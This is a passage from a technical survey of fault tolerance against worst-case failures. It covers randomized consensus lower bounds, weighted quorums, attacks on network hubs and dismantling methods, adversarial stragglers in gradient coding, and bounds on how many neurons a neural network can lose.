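An adversary that cannot see the coins loses most of its power. In *Simple constant-time consensus protocols in realistic failure models*, Chor, Merritt and Shmoys achieved agreement in constant expected time in several models with crashes and lost messages. According to Kowalski and Mirek, the result covers a non-adaptive adversary that can crash a minority of the processes.

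Ben-Or's slides give a simple protocol for this case. Each process draws a random number between 0 and n³, and the one with the smallest number becomes the leader and flips the coin. The range is wide enough that a tie is very unlikely. An adversary that has chosen a minority of victims beforehand misses the leader more than half the time.

Kowalski and Mirek call their compromise adversary weakly adaptive. It must choose its f possible victims in advance, but it can decide later when to crash them. In their protocol, each process becomes a leader with probability 1/(n − f). There are n/(n − f) leaders on average, and with probability at least 0.6 at least one of them is not on the adversary's list. The leaders agree on a result among themselves and announce it twice. Receiving the second announcement guarantees that every other process received the first.

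They proved that the expected number of rounds is of order √(n / ((n − f) log(n/(n − f)))), and that no protocol can do better by more than a constant factor. For 10,000 processes the formulas give the following values, constants aside:

| Crashes allowed | Adversary sees the flips, then chooses | Adversary names its victims first | Deterministic protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 | 2 | 5,001 |
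| 9,000 | 30 | 2 | 9,001 |
| 9,900 | 33 | 5 | 9,901 |
| 9,990 | 33 | 12 | 9,991 |

Their lower bound also holds for a non-adaptive adversary, which must fix in advance both whom it crashes and when. Choosing the timing later therefore barely helps an adversary that has already committed to its victims. The fully adaptive adversary is dangerous because it can choose whom to crash after seeing the coins.

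Even a short delay in the adversary's information can matter. Robinson, Scheideler and Setzer (2018), in *Breaking the Ω̃(√n) Barrier*, studied a late adversary, which knows the system's full state as of one round earlier but can't see the current flips. It is stronger than a crash adversary in other respects, because it can cut off a new set of up to one-sixteenth of the nodes in every round, with no limit on the total.

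In their protocol, every node sends its value to six others picked at random. A node that receives at least three values picks three of them at random and adopts the majority. A node that receives fewer, or that the adversary has blocked, has no value until it again receives at least three. After O(log n) rounds, all but a small fraction of the nodes hold the same value.

The direction of the messages is essential. In an earlier protocol that inspired this one, nodes ask random others for their values and receive the answers a round later. An adversary whose information is one round old can see from the requests who is about to influence whom, and still has time to act. When nodes send their values without waiting for a request, the adversary learns who the recipients were too late to act.

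Robinson and colleagues show that agreement takes a number of rounds proportional to n against an adversary that can block nodes in this way and has an up-to-date view. Part of the contrast comes from their easier goal, which lets a small fraction of the nodes end up with the wrong value or none. The contrast also grows with n. For 10,000 nodes, log n is about 9 and √(n/log n) is about 33, which is not a large difference given the unknown constants. For a trillion nodes, they are about 28 and 190,000.

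Another way to keep the random result from the adversary is to delay producing it. Ben-Or's slides outline a quantum protocol in which every process distributes pieces of entangled quantum states, and no process measures them until all the messages have arrived. The measurements then determine the leader and the coin at once. The adversary has to choose which messages to stop before the result exists, so it has no advantage over a non-adaptive one, and agreement again takes a constant number of rounds on average. Efron notes that many ordinary protocols also achieve constant or nearly constant time when the processes can communicate over private channels.

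### Lost messages and corrupted processes

An omission failure is more severe than a crash and less severe than a Byzantine failure. The faulty process keeps following the protocol, but the adversary may delete any message it sends or receives. The adversary can use the same process again in later rounds, which it can't do with a crashed one. For about forty years, the fastest known protocol for this model against an adaptive adversary was a deterministic one by Dolev and Strong, which takes a number of rounds proportional to n.

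Hajiaghayi, Kowalski and Olkowski (2024), in *Nearly-Optimal Consensus Tolerating Adaptive Omissions*, reduced this to order √n log² n, provided that fewer than one process in thirty is faulty. Their bound matches the lower bound for crashes, apart from powers of log n. The lower bound applies here too because an adversary can imitate a crash by deleting all of a process's messages.

Because identifying faulty processes would take too many messages, each process in their protocol checks only whether it still receives messages from enough of a fixed set of neighbours, and stops voting if it doesn't. A faulty process that communicates well enough may keep voting. The remaining processes vote repeatedly. Each sets its vote to 1 if more than 60% of the votes it counts are 1s, to 0 if fewer than half are, and by a coin flip otherwise. It is ready to decide once the share of 1s rises above 90%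 or falls below 10%.

The improvement applies to very large systems. For 10,000 processes, √n log² n is about 8,500, while a deterministic protocol that tolerates the 333 failures allowed here needs only 334 rounds. Ignoring constants, the new protocol would start to need fewer rounds at around 100 million processes.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also measured how much randomness a fast protocol needs. When a constant fraction of the processes may be faulty and the processes consult a random source about n times in total, or once each on average, the protocol needs on the order of n/log n rounds, hardly fewer than a deterministic one. To finish in about √n rounds, a protocol needs each process to consult the source about √n times, ignoring powers of log n. The adversary can't plan for fresh random flips, so a protocol that runs short of them becomes predictable again.

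Until 2026, the crash bound was also the best lower bound known for full Byzantine corruption, although the fastest protocols took many more rounds. Dufoulon and Pandurangan narrowed the gap in 2025 with a faster protocol. It divides the processes into committees, each of which produces a coin by majority vote. To spoil a committee's coin, the adversary must corrupt more than about the square root of the committee's size, and its corruption budget limits how many committees it can spoil. When f is small compared with n, the protocol takes on the order of f² log n / n rounds.

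Efron then raised the lower bound to order f²/(n log n), using an attack planned for the whole run at once instead of round by round.

1. Imagine all the coin flips fixed in advance. The protocol is then deterministic, and the argument from the 1980s yields a plan of at most one crash per round that keeps it undecided for R rounds.

2. The number of such plans is limited, at roughly n to a power proportional to R. So there must be one plan that works for at least one in that many of all the possible coin flips. Chor, Merritt and Shmoys had used the same counting argument.

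3. The adversary follows this plan and uses corrupt processes to steer the actual flips into the rare set for which it works. Efron proves that forcing an event of probability p takes on the order of √(n log(1/p)) corruptions, which here comes to √(nR log n).

To keep the decision open, a crash adversary must crash another √(n log n) processes in each round, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A corrupting adversary can reuse its corrupt processes in every later round, so the number it needs grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. For example, it can keep the decision open a hundred times as long with ten times as many corruptions.

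Ignoring constant factors, an adversary that can crash 3,000 of 10,000 processes can delay agreement for about 10 rounds, and one that can corrupt 3,000 can delay it for at least about 98. The best known protocol for that many corruptions, which Chor and Coan published in 1985, takes about 326 rounds.

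## Weighted votes and network hubs: finding the worst set to remove

The processes in an agreement protocol start out equal, but in many systems the components have unequal roles from the start. An adversary with a description of such a system can rank its components by votes or links and remove the top ones. With weighted votes, this removes the most damaging set. In networks it often doesn't, and no known efficient method always finds the worst set.

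### Votes of different sizes

When several servers each keep a copy of a file, a program reading the file must be able to find the latest version. Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, gave each copy a number of votes. A program must reach a set of copies with at least r votes to read the file, called a read quorum, and a set with at least w votes to write it, called a write quorum. Because r + w must exceed the total number of votes, every read quorum overlaps every write quorum, so a reader always reaches at least one up-to-date copy.

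In one of Gifford's examples, a local server has two votes and two remote servers have one each. A read needs two votes and a write needs three (r = 2, w = 3), so the local server can handle reads alone, and every write depends on it. If it crashes, the remote servers can still handle reads but not writes. If one remote server crashes instead, reads and writes both still work. When each server is unavailable 1% of the time, writes fail about 1% of the time and reads 0.02%. With one vote per server and r = w = 2, both would fail about 0.03% of the time.

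Many systems require more than half of all votes for every operation. Heydari, Silvestre and Bessani (2023) state in *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* that for such a system to keep working when f servers crash, the f servers with the most votes must together hold less than half of the total. No other f servers hold more votes than these, so a system that survives losing them survives losing any f.

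In *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication*, Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues (2026) prove a version for any threshold. The survivors can always reach the threshold if and only if it is at most the total weight minus the f largest weights. In Gifford's example, removing the largest weight leaves 2, which is enough for r but not for w.

This makes the worst set easy to find, because the adversary only has to sort the servers by weight and take the top f.

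### Three crashes among seven servers

Suppose seven servers have weights 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The total is 11, so a majority needs 6. The two heaviest servers hold 5 votes, which leaves exactly 6, so the system survives any two crashes. With three crashes, the outcome depends on which servers fail:

| Weights of the crashed servers | Number of such sets | Votes left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
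| 3, 2, 2 | 1 | 4 | stops |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 5 | stops |
| 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | continues |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 6 | continues |
| 2, 1, 1 | 12 | 7 | continues |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 8 | continues |

Of the 35 possible triples, 9 stop the system, so three random crashes stop it only about a quarter of the time. An adversary who chooses which three servers crash can always stop it. Seven servers with one vote each would survive any three crashes, because the four remaining votes are still a majority.

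Designers accept this loss of tolerance for the sake of speed. With equal weights, every decision needs four servers. With the unequal weights, three can be enough, and if they are the fastest three, the system doesn't have to wait for the rest. But when servers holding a majority of the weight crash, only a minority remains, so any weighting that lets three of the seven servers decide also lets three crashes stop the system. Here, the nine triples that can decide by themselves are the same nine whose loss stops it.

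### Groups that no weights can describe

A designer can also skip votes and simply list the groups of servers that may act, as long as every two groups share a member. Garcia-Molina and Barbara (1985), in *How to Assign Votes in a Distributed System*, showed that this method is more general than voting. Take seven servers, numbered 1 to 7, and allow these groups to act:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356.

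Any two of the seven groups share exactly one server. No assignment of weights produces this list of groups. Each group would need more than half the votes, so the seven groups' votes would add up to more than 3.5 times the total. But each server belongs to three groups, so they add up to exactly three times the total.

All seven servers are equally important here, since each belongs to three groups, and any two crashes leave at least two groups intact. Ranking individual servers therefore can't show which three crashes would stop the system. Crashing 1, 2 and 3 hits every group and stops it, while crashing 1, 2 and 4 leaves the group 356 intact. The only fatal triples are the seven groups themselves, and the other 28 are harmless.

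### Weights that change during operation

The speed of servers and connections varies, so some recent systems adjust the weights as they run. *WOC* (2025) describes Cabinet, a protocol that weights each server by how quickly it has been responding. The t + 1 heaviest servers drive each decision, where t is the number of failures the system should tolerate.

Weight changes that are safe separately can break the majority rule together. Suppose four servers have weight 1 each and the system must survive one crash. Raising one server's weight to 2.5 is safe because that is less than half the new total of 5.5. Lowering another server's weight to 0.5 would also be safe on its own. But with both changes, the total is 5, so the heaviest server has half the weight and its crash alone could stop the system.

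Heydari and colleagues proved that, in an asynchronous system, enforcing the rule while weights change freely is as hard as reaching consensus. Their argument, with seven servers and f = 2, goes as follows:

1. Two servers have weight 1.5 and five have weight 0.8, for a total of 7. The heaviest pair holds 3, just under half.
2. Each heavy server asks to gain 0.5, and each light one asks to lose 0.5. Any one of these changes is safe, but any two would give the heavy pair half the total.
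3. A correct procedure must therefore grant exactly one request. If each server has also proposed a value, they can all adopt the value of the server whose request succeeded, and they have reached consensus.

The 1985 impossibility theorem rules this out if even one server may crash, so Heydari and colleagues restrict the changes. A server may give away only its own weight, and it must keep more than W/(2(n − f)), where W is the total weight. With seven servers, a total weight of 7 and f = 2, each server must keep more than 0.7. Any five survivors then hold more than 3.5, half the total. Each server can check its own limit without consulting the others.

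The restriction makes it harder to recover from crashes. Suppose two servers have weights 1.6 and 1.4, five others have weight 0.8 each, and the two heaviest crash. The other five can't take over the lost weight. They hold 4.0 in total, but any four of them hold only 3.2, so all five must take part in every decision.

Adjustable weights also let an adversary make its own servers important. Chotkan and colleagues point out that servers measure and report their own network delays, so a Byzantine server can influence the weights with false reports. It can also gain a large weight and then delay its messages. Their system filters out implausible reports and allows many different weights instead of the usual two, so that performance degrades more gradually when heavily weighted servers misbehave.

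### Removing the hubs of a network

The simplest way to rank nodes in a network is by degree, the number of links each node has. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two model networks with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each. They placed the first network's links at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four. They built the second by adding one node at a time, making each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many.

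Removing the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the average distance between nodes in the scale-free network, while removing 5% at random left it unchanged. Random removal shrank the largest connected piece slowly, as single nodes dropped off. When the best-connected nodes were removed first, the network broke into small pieces once 18% of its nodes were gone.

Albert and colleagues then tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each an autonomous system, meaning a whole network run by one organisation, such as an internet provider. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average distance between nodes, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map broke into fragments when about 3% of the nodes were removed, starting with the best connected. A sample of 325,729 web pages did so at 6.7%.

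Albert and colleagues' figure for the evenly linked network is doubtful. They reported that it broke up when about 28% of its nodes were removed, whether at random or by degree. Their figures come from a preprint that predates an *Erratum* (2001) in *Nature*. The formulas that other physicists soon applied to the problem give 75% for random removal and about 36% for removal by degree. If the formulas are right, an attack by degree needs only about half as many removals as random failure, even in a network without hubs.

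### How many hubs must go

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, explained why hubs protect a network against random failure. A randomly wired network holds together as long as the node at the end of a random link has, on average, more than one other link. Hubs raise this average because they have so many links that a random link is likely to end at one. If the average is 100, 99% of the nodes can fail at random before it falls to one.

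In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^−α. Cohen and colleagues took α to be about 2.5 for the Internet and found that it would break up only if more than 99% of its nodes failed at random.

In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), they calculated what happens when the best-connected nodes go first. The attack removes the nodes with the most onward links, and it also removes links from the survivors. For α = 2.5 and a minimum of one link per node, their equation reduces to

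u + 1/u = 3,

where u² is the highest degree left after the attack. The solution is u ≈ 2.62, so every node with more than about seven links must go. These nodes make up 1/u³, or 5.6%, of the network, but they hold 1/u, or 38%, of all link ends.

Dorogovtsev and Mendes argue in their *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* that even this overstates the network's tolerance. Cohen and colleagues treated the number of links per node as a continuous quantity, which underestimates how many nodes have only one link. With whole numbers, the share of such nodes is about 75%, compared with about 46% in the simulations by Cohen and colleagues. The exact calculation lowers the threshold from 5.6% to about 2%.

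An attacker may not know all the hubs, but *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* reports that even a little knowledge of the best-connected nodes greatly reduces the number of removals needed. However, *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* describes simulations on an Internet map of 6,470 nodes in which an attack is far less effective if it misses the biggest hub. This is probably because that hub has 1,458 links, which connect it to more than a fifth of the other nodes.

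### The same links in a different arrangement

These calculations assume that nodes are linked at random, given the number of links each one has. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that this assumption is wrong for routers, the machines that forward Internet traffic. A router can process only a limited amount of data per second, so a router with many links has little capacity for each. Long-distance links are expensive, so engineers build few of them and make them fast. The core of the network therefore consists of routers with a few fast links, while routers with many links sit at the edge and connect users over slow links.

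To show the difference this makes, Doyle and colleagues compared small networks with exactly the same distribution of links per node. One had its hubs at the centre, and another, modelled on the American academic network Abilene, had them at the edge. Given realistic limits on each router, the Abilene-like network could carry 576 gigabits per second, while the hub-centred one could carry 4.9.

They then removed routers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage, and measured how much of the original traffic could still get through by other routes. In the hub-centred network the worst routers to lose were the hubs, and performance collapsed. In the Abilene-like network the worst were core routers with few links, and performance held up much better. Removing one of its hubs cut off only that hub's own low-speed users. Even after substantial damage, this network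 carried more traffic than the intact hub-centred one.

Networks like this almost never arise when a computer draws links at random, so studies based on random models had missed them. The comparison disproves the general claim that a network with a few highly connected nodes is fragile to their loss. It is weaker evidence about Albert and colleagues' map, in which each node was an organisation's whole network rather than a router. Crashing one node would mean crashing many machines, so the 3% threshold is a poor guide to how many machines an attacker would have to disable.

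According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet's real weakness is that worms, viruses and hijacked machines can use its protocols to do harm. Those same protocols route traffic around components that disappear. In the terms used for agreement protocols, the Internet tolerates crashes well but Byzantine failures badly.

### Why the best-connected nodes can be the wrong choice

Ranking nodes by degree can fail even when the only goal is to disconnect them. For example, suppose a network has two groups of ten nodes, with every node linked to all the others in its group. Two more nodes, the bridges, connect the groups. Each bridge is linked to the same three nodes in each group, the gateways.

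The gateways have 11 links each, the other group members 9, and the bridges only 6. Crashing any single node leaves the remaining 21 connected, so testing the nodes one at a time does not identify the bridges as critical. Of the 231 possible pairs of crashes, 230 leave the remaining 20 nodes connected, so all 190 pairs of survivors can still communicate. Only crashing both bridges splits the network, and then just 90 pairs can communicate. An adversary that chooses nodes by degree would crash two gateways, which leaves all the other nodes connected.

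The general problem of choosing the f nodes in a network whose removal leaves the fewest pairs of survivors connected is called the critical node problem. It is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case efficiently could also be used to solve thousands of other problems efficiently. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

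The proof uses the fact that removing f nodes leaves no connected pairs exactly when every link loses at least one of its two ends. So any method for the critical node problem could also tell whether some f nodes touch every link. Deciding that is the vertex cover problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972.

In the example with two bridges, a computer can check all 231 pairs instantly. But there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 nodes from 1,000, which is too many to check. An algorithm may still find the worst set by exploiting the structure of a particular network, but no known method does so efficiently for every network.

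### Methods for taking a network apart

The reverse problem, network dismantling, is to break a network into small pieces with as few removals as possible. Many methods start by destroying loops, because a connected network without loops is a tree, and trees are easy to cut. Fewer than 100 well-chosen removals break any tree of a million nodes into pieces of at most 10,000. In many large random networks, almost all the removals needed for dismantling are those that destroy the loops. *Onion-like networks are both robust and resilient* notes that attacks on loops do more damage than attacks on hubs.

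In *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, Morone and Makse (2015) scored each node by its surroundings as well as its own links. A node's score, called collective influence, is its degree minus one, multiplied by the sum of the same quantity over all nodes a fixed number of steps away. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats.

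At a distance of one step, a node with three links to hubs of 50 links each scores 2 × (3 × 49) = 294. A hub with 49 dead-end neighbours and one neighbour with four links scores 49 × 3 = 147, because dead ends contribute nothing. Morone and Makse found that the nodes whose removal breaks up a network include many with few links, which a ranking by degree would miss.

The score works best in networks with few short loops. In the example with two bridges, each bridge scores 300, each ordinary group member 624 and each gateway 860, so the score ranks the bridges last, as a ranking by degree does.

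More recent methods train a neural network to choose which nodes to remove. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) introduced one, MIND, and compared it with eight other methods. Scores are scaled so that MIND gets 100 on every network, and lower is better. On 14 biological and social networks, a simple method that repeatedly removes the node with the most remaining links scored between 101 and 132, with a median of 108. On four of the 14, at least one other method scored better than MIND.

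Another competing method ranks nodes by betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through them. It would immediately find the two bridges in the example, because every path between the groups uses one of them. But it did worse than the degree method on 13 of the 14 real networks.

In *NetBreaker*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested dismantling methods under a common procedure, because earlier studies had used different networks and criteria. They found that learned methods don't consistently beat strong methods without learning, and that the results vary with the type of network and the measure of success. Since no method is best everywhere, someone who wants to know how many removals a network can withstand should try several and use the most damaging result. This gives only an upper limit on the network's tolerance, because a better attack may exist.

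### Slow machines in distributed training

The same difficulty appears when many machines train a model together. Each machine uses its share of the training data to compute a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's weights. A central server adds up the gradients and applies the result. Machines that respond too late are called stragglers. If the server goes ahead without them, they count as crashed for that step.

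Gradient coding protects against this by giving each share of the data to several machines. Each machine sends one combination of its gradients, and the server tries to reconstruct the full sum from the combinations that arrive. The simplest design, the fractional repetition code, divides the machines into groups and gives every machine in a group the same work. With 100 machines, 100 shares and five copies of each share, there are 20 groups of five machines, and each group handles five shares. The server needs an answer from at least one machine in each group.

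Ten random stragglers include every machine in a group only about once in 15,000 steps. An adversary that chooses the ten can make all the machines in two groups straggle, which removes 10% of the data. It can easily find this set because the groups are part of the design. *Approximate Gradient Coding with Optimal Decoding* (2020) notes that the code handles chosen stragglers worse than other designs that make as many copies. It also notes that stragglers may not be random even without an attacker, because some machines have slower hardware and some data takes longer to process.

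Less regular designs make the worst set harder to find. *Approximate Gradient Coding via Sparse Random Graphs* (2017) proves that choosing the most damaging stragglers is NP-hard in general, and suggests that the average error may therefore be a more useful measure than the worst-case error. *Gradient Coding via the Stochastic Block Model* (2018) further concludes that some codes might be safe against any adversary with limited computing time.

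That protection is limited, because an adversary can do damage without finding the worst set. It can pick one share, silence every machine that holds it, and move on to another. If each share has five copies, ten stragglers are enough to erase at least two shares under any design. *Gradient Coding Based on Block Designs for Mitigating Adversarial Stragglers* (2019) describes a fast algorithm that always does at least this much damage. The hardness result applies only to damage beyond that. With the fractional repetition code, the worst set of ten stragglers erases ten shares, compared with the guaranteed two.

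The same paper proposes designs that spread the copies as evenly as possible, so that every two machines have the same number of shares in common. For example, if the numbers in the seven groups of servers listed earlier stand for machines and the groups stand for shares of data, each share has three copies and any two machines have exactly one share in common. Three stragglers can erase at most one of the seven shares. Within a certain class of codes, no other design makes the adversary silence more machines to cause a given error.

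### When a ranking is enough

Ranking components by the loss each one causes identifies the worst set to remove whenever those losses add up, as in the sum of ten components. Votes meet this condition even though the system fails suddenly, because each crash removes a fixed number of votes regardless of which components have already crashed.

Losses interact when the damage from one crash depends on the others. For example, two hubs may connect the same nodes, so removing the second adds little damage once the first is gone. A greedy search handles this overlap fairly well, because it recalculates the damage after each removal and then takes the worst component left. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible damage if a loss never does more damage when more components are already missing. Some searches for critical neurons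 in language models are also greedy.

The guarantee disappears when components back each other up. Crashing one bridge does nothing if another can take its place, so a greedy search has no reason to start with it. Similarly, if five machines hold the same data, the first four crashes do no damage, but the fifth loses all the data. An adversary can often get around this by searching for groups of components instead of single ones. It can pick a share of the data and crash every machine that holds it, or use an efficient algorithm to find the smallest set of nodes that separates two parts of a network. This works only if the adversary knows which components back each other up.

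## How many neurons can crash: from early studies to the 2017 bound

In the early 1990s, many engineers assumed that neural networks naturally tolerate failures. Deodhare explains the reasoning in *Fault tolerance in feedforward neural networks using minimax optimization*. Many units share the work, so each contributes little, and losing one should hardly affect the result. Brain cells die all the time without erasing particular memories, which seemed to support this view. Engineers therefore expected a damaged network to degrade gracefully, getting slightly worse with each failure instead of breaking down.

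The argument works only if training spreads the work evenly across neurons, which backpropagation, the standard training method, isn't designed to do. It repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the network's error on the training examples. It measures this error with every neuron working, so a network that depends heavily on one neuron can score as well as one that spreads the work evenly.

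### Extra neurons that did not help

In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* (1994), Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka tested the belief for the US Air Force. One well-known network checks whether a string of six symbols reads the same in both directions. It has two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output), and losing either is catastrophic. Larger networks they trained for the same task in the ordinary way were also fragile.

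Mehrotra and colleagues then trained networks of various sizes to tell which quarter of a square a point lies in, and damaged one weight at a time. As the number of hidden neurons rose from two to four, the average damage fell, but the worst damage did not. They concluded that the additional neurons were useless. The average had fallen only because it included more weights that didn't matter.

Their remedy was to delete the neurons that contributed little and copy the most sensitive one. The copy receives the same inputs as the original, and both neurons use half the original value of each outgoing weight. Copying the neuron this way doesn't change the function the network computes, but a crash of either neuron now does half the damage.

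In one test, a network with ten hidden neurons sorted iris flowers into three species with 94% accuracy on the test flowers. Forcing one hidden neuron to output 0 lowered accuracy to 82% on average and 66% in the worst case. Mehrotra and colleagues also built a version with 40 hidden neurons by copying sensitive neurons and splitting others until every weight was small enough for an Intel chip. Its accuracy was 96% when intact and 94% after the most damaging loss of a single neuron.

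### Training against the loss of one neuron

Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, had already proposed using many hidden neurons and limiting each to a small, equal share of the output. They were mainly concerned with neurons that get stuck at the power supply voltage, which can do much more harm than neurons that stop producing output.

In *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks*, Neti, Schneider and Young (1992) searched for weights that fitted the training examples while limiting the harm from losing any single hidden neuron. They were studying how the auditory system locates sounds. The outer ear filters a sound differently depending on its direction, and their network had to work out the direction from the filtered sound. They found weights that met both conditions, and the resulting networks did better on new examples than networks trained by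 plain backpropagation.

Deodhare, Vidyasagar and Keerthi (1998), in *Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant Feedforward Neural Networks Using Minimax Optimization*, treated the loss of one neuron as a minimax problem, in which the designer picks the weights that minimize the worst-case damage. This amounts to training against an adversary that can crash any one neuron. The resulting networks were only partly fault tolerant.

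A network with 100 hidden neurons can lose a single neuron in only 100 ways, but it can lose ten in far too many ways for a designer to train against each one. In *A Note on the Complexity of Reliability in Neural Networks*, Berman, Parberry and Schnitger (1992) considered many failures at once, but only random ones. They proved that, in their model, a network of n neurons can tolerate random malicious faults if it grows to a size of order n log n.

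### Neurons as separate machines

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui asked how many neurons a given network can lose, no matter which ones fail. The question matters for networks on chips that give each neuron its own physical circuit, because a single circuit can fail by itself. IBM had recently run image-recognition networks on such hardware using less than a third of a watt. The question hardly arises for networks run as ordinary software, because the whole computer fails at once and engineers can run copies on other computers.

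They assumed nothing about how the network was trained, and they ruled out retraining after a failure because an aircraft can't stop while its flight controller is retrained. Retraining may not be enough anyway. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) simulated networks with a single fault and found that retraining reduced the error but generally left a noticeable part of it.

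Real networks can tolerate crashes only because they have more neurons than they need, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call over-provisioning. The smallest network that does a job to the required accuracy can't lose any neuron and still do that job, because otherwise the remaining neurons would form an even smaller network that does it.

They cite the report by Mehrotra and colleagues among the evidence that over-provisioning leads to robustness, but the report supports this only for networks where the designer puts the extra neurons in the right places.

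### The error margin

Nobody knows the smallest possible size for a real task, because the correct output is known only for the training examples. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore measure the surplus by accuracy rather than by number of neurons. Let ε be the largest error the user can accept on any input, and ε′ the largest error the intact network makes. The error margin, ε − ε′, is how much error crashes may add. For example, if the user accepts errors up to 0.15 and the intact network is never off by more than 0.05, the margin is 0.10.

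Like the smallest size, ε′ is uncertain in practice because it covers every possible input, while tests cover only some. The bound on how far crashes can move the output doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the network's structure and weights.

### The bound for one layer

Suppose a network has a single layer of hidden neurons, and its output is the weighted sum

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N,

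where yᵢ is the value that neuron i sends. With the sigmoid as activation function, each yᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Let w_m be the largest of the output weights, ignoring signs. The bound on the number of crashes, f, takes four steps:

1. When a set of neurons crashes, the output loses the sum of wᵢyᵢ over that set.
2. No yᵢ exceeds 1, so the loss is at most the sum of the crashed neurons' weights, ignoring signs.
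3. No weight exceeds w_m, so f crashes cost at most f × w_m.
4. The intact network may already be wrong by ε′ in the same direction, so the total error is at most ε′ + f × w_m.

The total stays within ε, whichever neurons crash and whatever the input, if

f ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m.

The weights between the input and the hidden neurons don't appear in the formula. They determine when a neuron sends a high value, but the bound already assumes that every crashed neuron was sending the highest value possible.

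The loss can approach f × w_m only if the adversary crashes the neurons with the largest weights on an input that brings all their outputs close to 1. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out in slides from 2016 that unequal weights create a single point of failure. If one neuron's weight exceeds the margin, the formula doesn't guarantee that the network can tolerate even one crash, however small the other weights are.

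### Eight neurons and a margin of 0.10

Take eight neurons with output weights 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and five times 0.01, and a margin of 0.10. The formula gives 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5, so it guarantees two crashes. But it counts every crash as costing 0.04, and only one neuron has that weight. Stopping at step 2 of the derivation and adding up the largest weights gives a better guarantee:

| Crashes | Largest loss by the formula | Sum of the largest weights |
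|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The network therefore tolerates any four crashes, twice as many as the formula guarantees. Computing the sum takes only a sorted list of weights, so there is little reason to use the simpler formula when the weights are available. Five crashes can exceed the margin, but only if they include the three heaviest neurons, as 10 of the 56 possible sets of five do.

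If the same total weight of 0.14 were spread equally, each neuron would have 0.0175. Both methods would then guarantee five crashes.

### What "tight" means

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound tight, meaning that one more crash than it allows can push the error beyond ε. Their proof requires several things to be true at the same time:

- All the crashed neurons have the maximum weight, and these weights have the same sign.
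- A single input makes all of them send values close to 1.
- On that input, the intact network's error is already close to ε′, and the crashes push it further in the same direction.

The proof assumes that such an input and such a set of neurons exist, as they do in some networks. Suppose five neurons each have a weight of 0.04 and output 0.95 on an input for which the intact network's output is already too low by ε′. Crashing three of them lowers the output by another 0.114, more than the margin of 0.10. So no bound based only on the margin and w_m can safely allow more than two crashes for these values.

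But the proof reads as though it covered every network, and the example with eight neurons shows that it doesn't. In that example, the formula allows only two crashes, even though no three crashes can exceed the margin. The bound is the best possible for someone who knows only the largest weight, but a particular network may tolerate many more crashes.

The sum of the largest weights can also overestimate the effect of crashes. Suppose one neuron responds to high values of an input and another to low values, with outputs φ(s) and φ(−s). For the sigmoid, these outputs always add up to 1. If both neurons have weight 0.04, crashing both removes exactly 0.04 on every input, while either method allows for 0.08.

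The number of crashes a network tolerates also depends on the signs of its weights. If the weight of 0.03 in the example were −0.03, crashing that neuron would raise the output, while crashing the others would lower it. The adversary would then do the most damage by crashing only neurons with positive weights. The six largest positive weights add up to 0.10, so the network would tolerate any six crashes instead of four.

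A neuron's output may also never get close to 1. If none of the neurons with weight 0.04 ever sent more than 0.8, three crashes would remove at most 0.096 and stay within the margin. For a single layer, a neuron's highest output is easy to compute by setting each input with a positive weight to its maximum and the others to their minimum. Finding the worst input for a whole set of neurons is harder, because an input that raises one neuron's output may lower another's. Mehrotra and colleagues had similarly found that the individual connections whose failure did the most harm had large weights, but that the failure of some connections with large weights did little harm because the signals they multiplied were small.

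### Several layers

In a deeper network, a crash also changes what the surviving neurons send. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the total effect with a quantity they call forward error propagation, or Fep. For a network with L layers,

Fep = C × Σₗ [ fₗ × K^(L−l) × w_out × Πⱼ (Nⱼ − fⱼ) wⱼ ].

The sum Σ runs over all layers l from 1 to L. The product Π runs over the layers j that come after layer l, and counts as 1 if there are none. The terms are:

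- **fₗ** is the number of neurons that fail in layer l.
- **C** is the largest value that a failed neuron can send. For crashes it is replaced by the largest value that a working neuron can send, which is 1 for the sigmoid.
- **K** is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, its steepest slope. A change in a neuron's input can change its output by at most K times as much. The standard sigmoid has K = 1/4. The error passes through L − l further layers, so K appears L − l times.
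- **Nⱼ − fⱼ** is the number of surviving neurons in layer j, all of which may pass the error on.
- **wⱼ** is the largest weight on the connections into layer j, and **w_out** is the largest weight from the last layer to the output.

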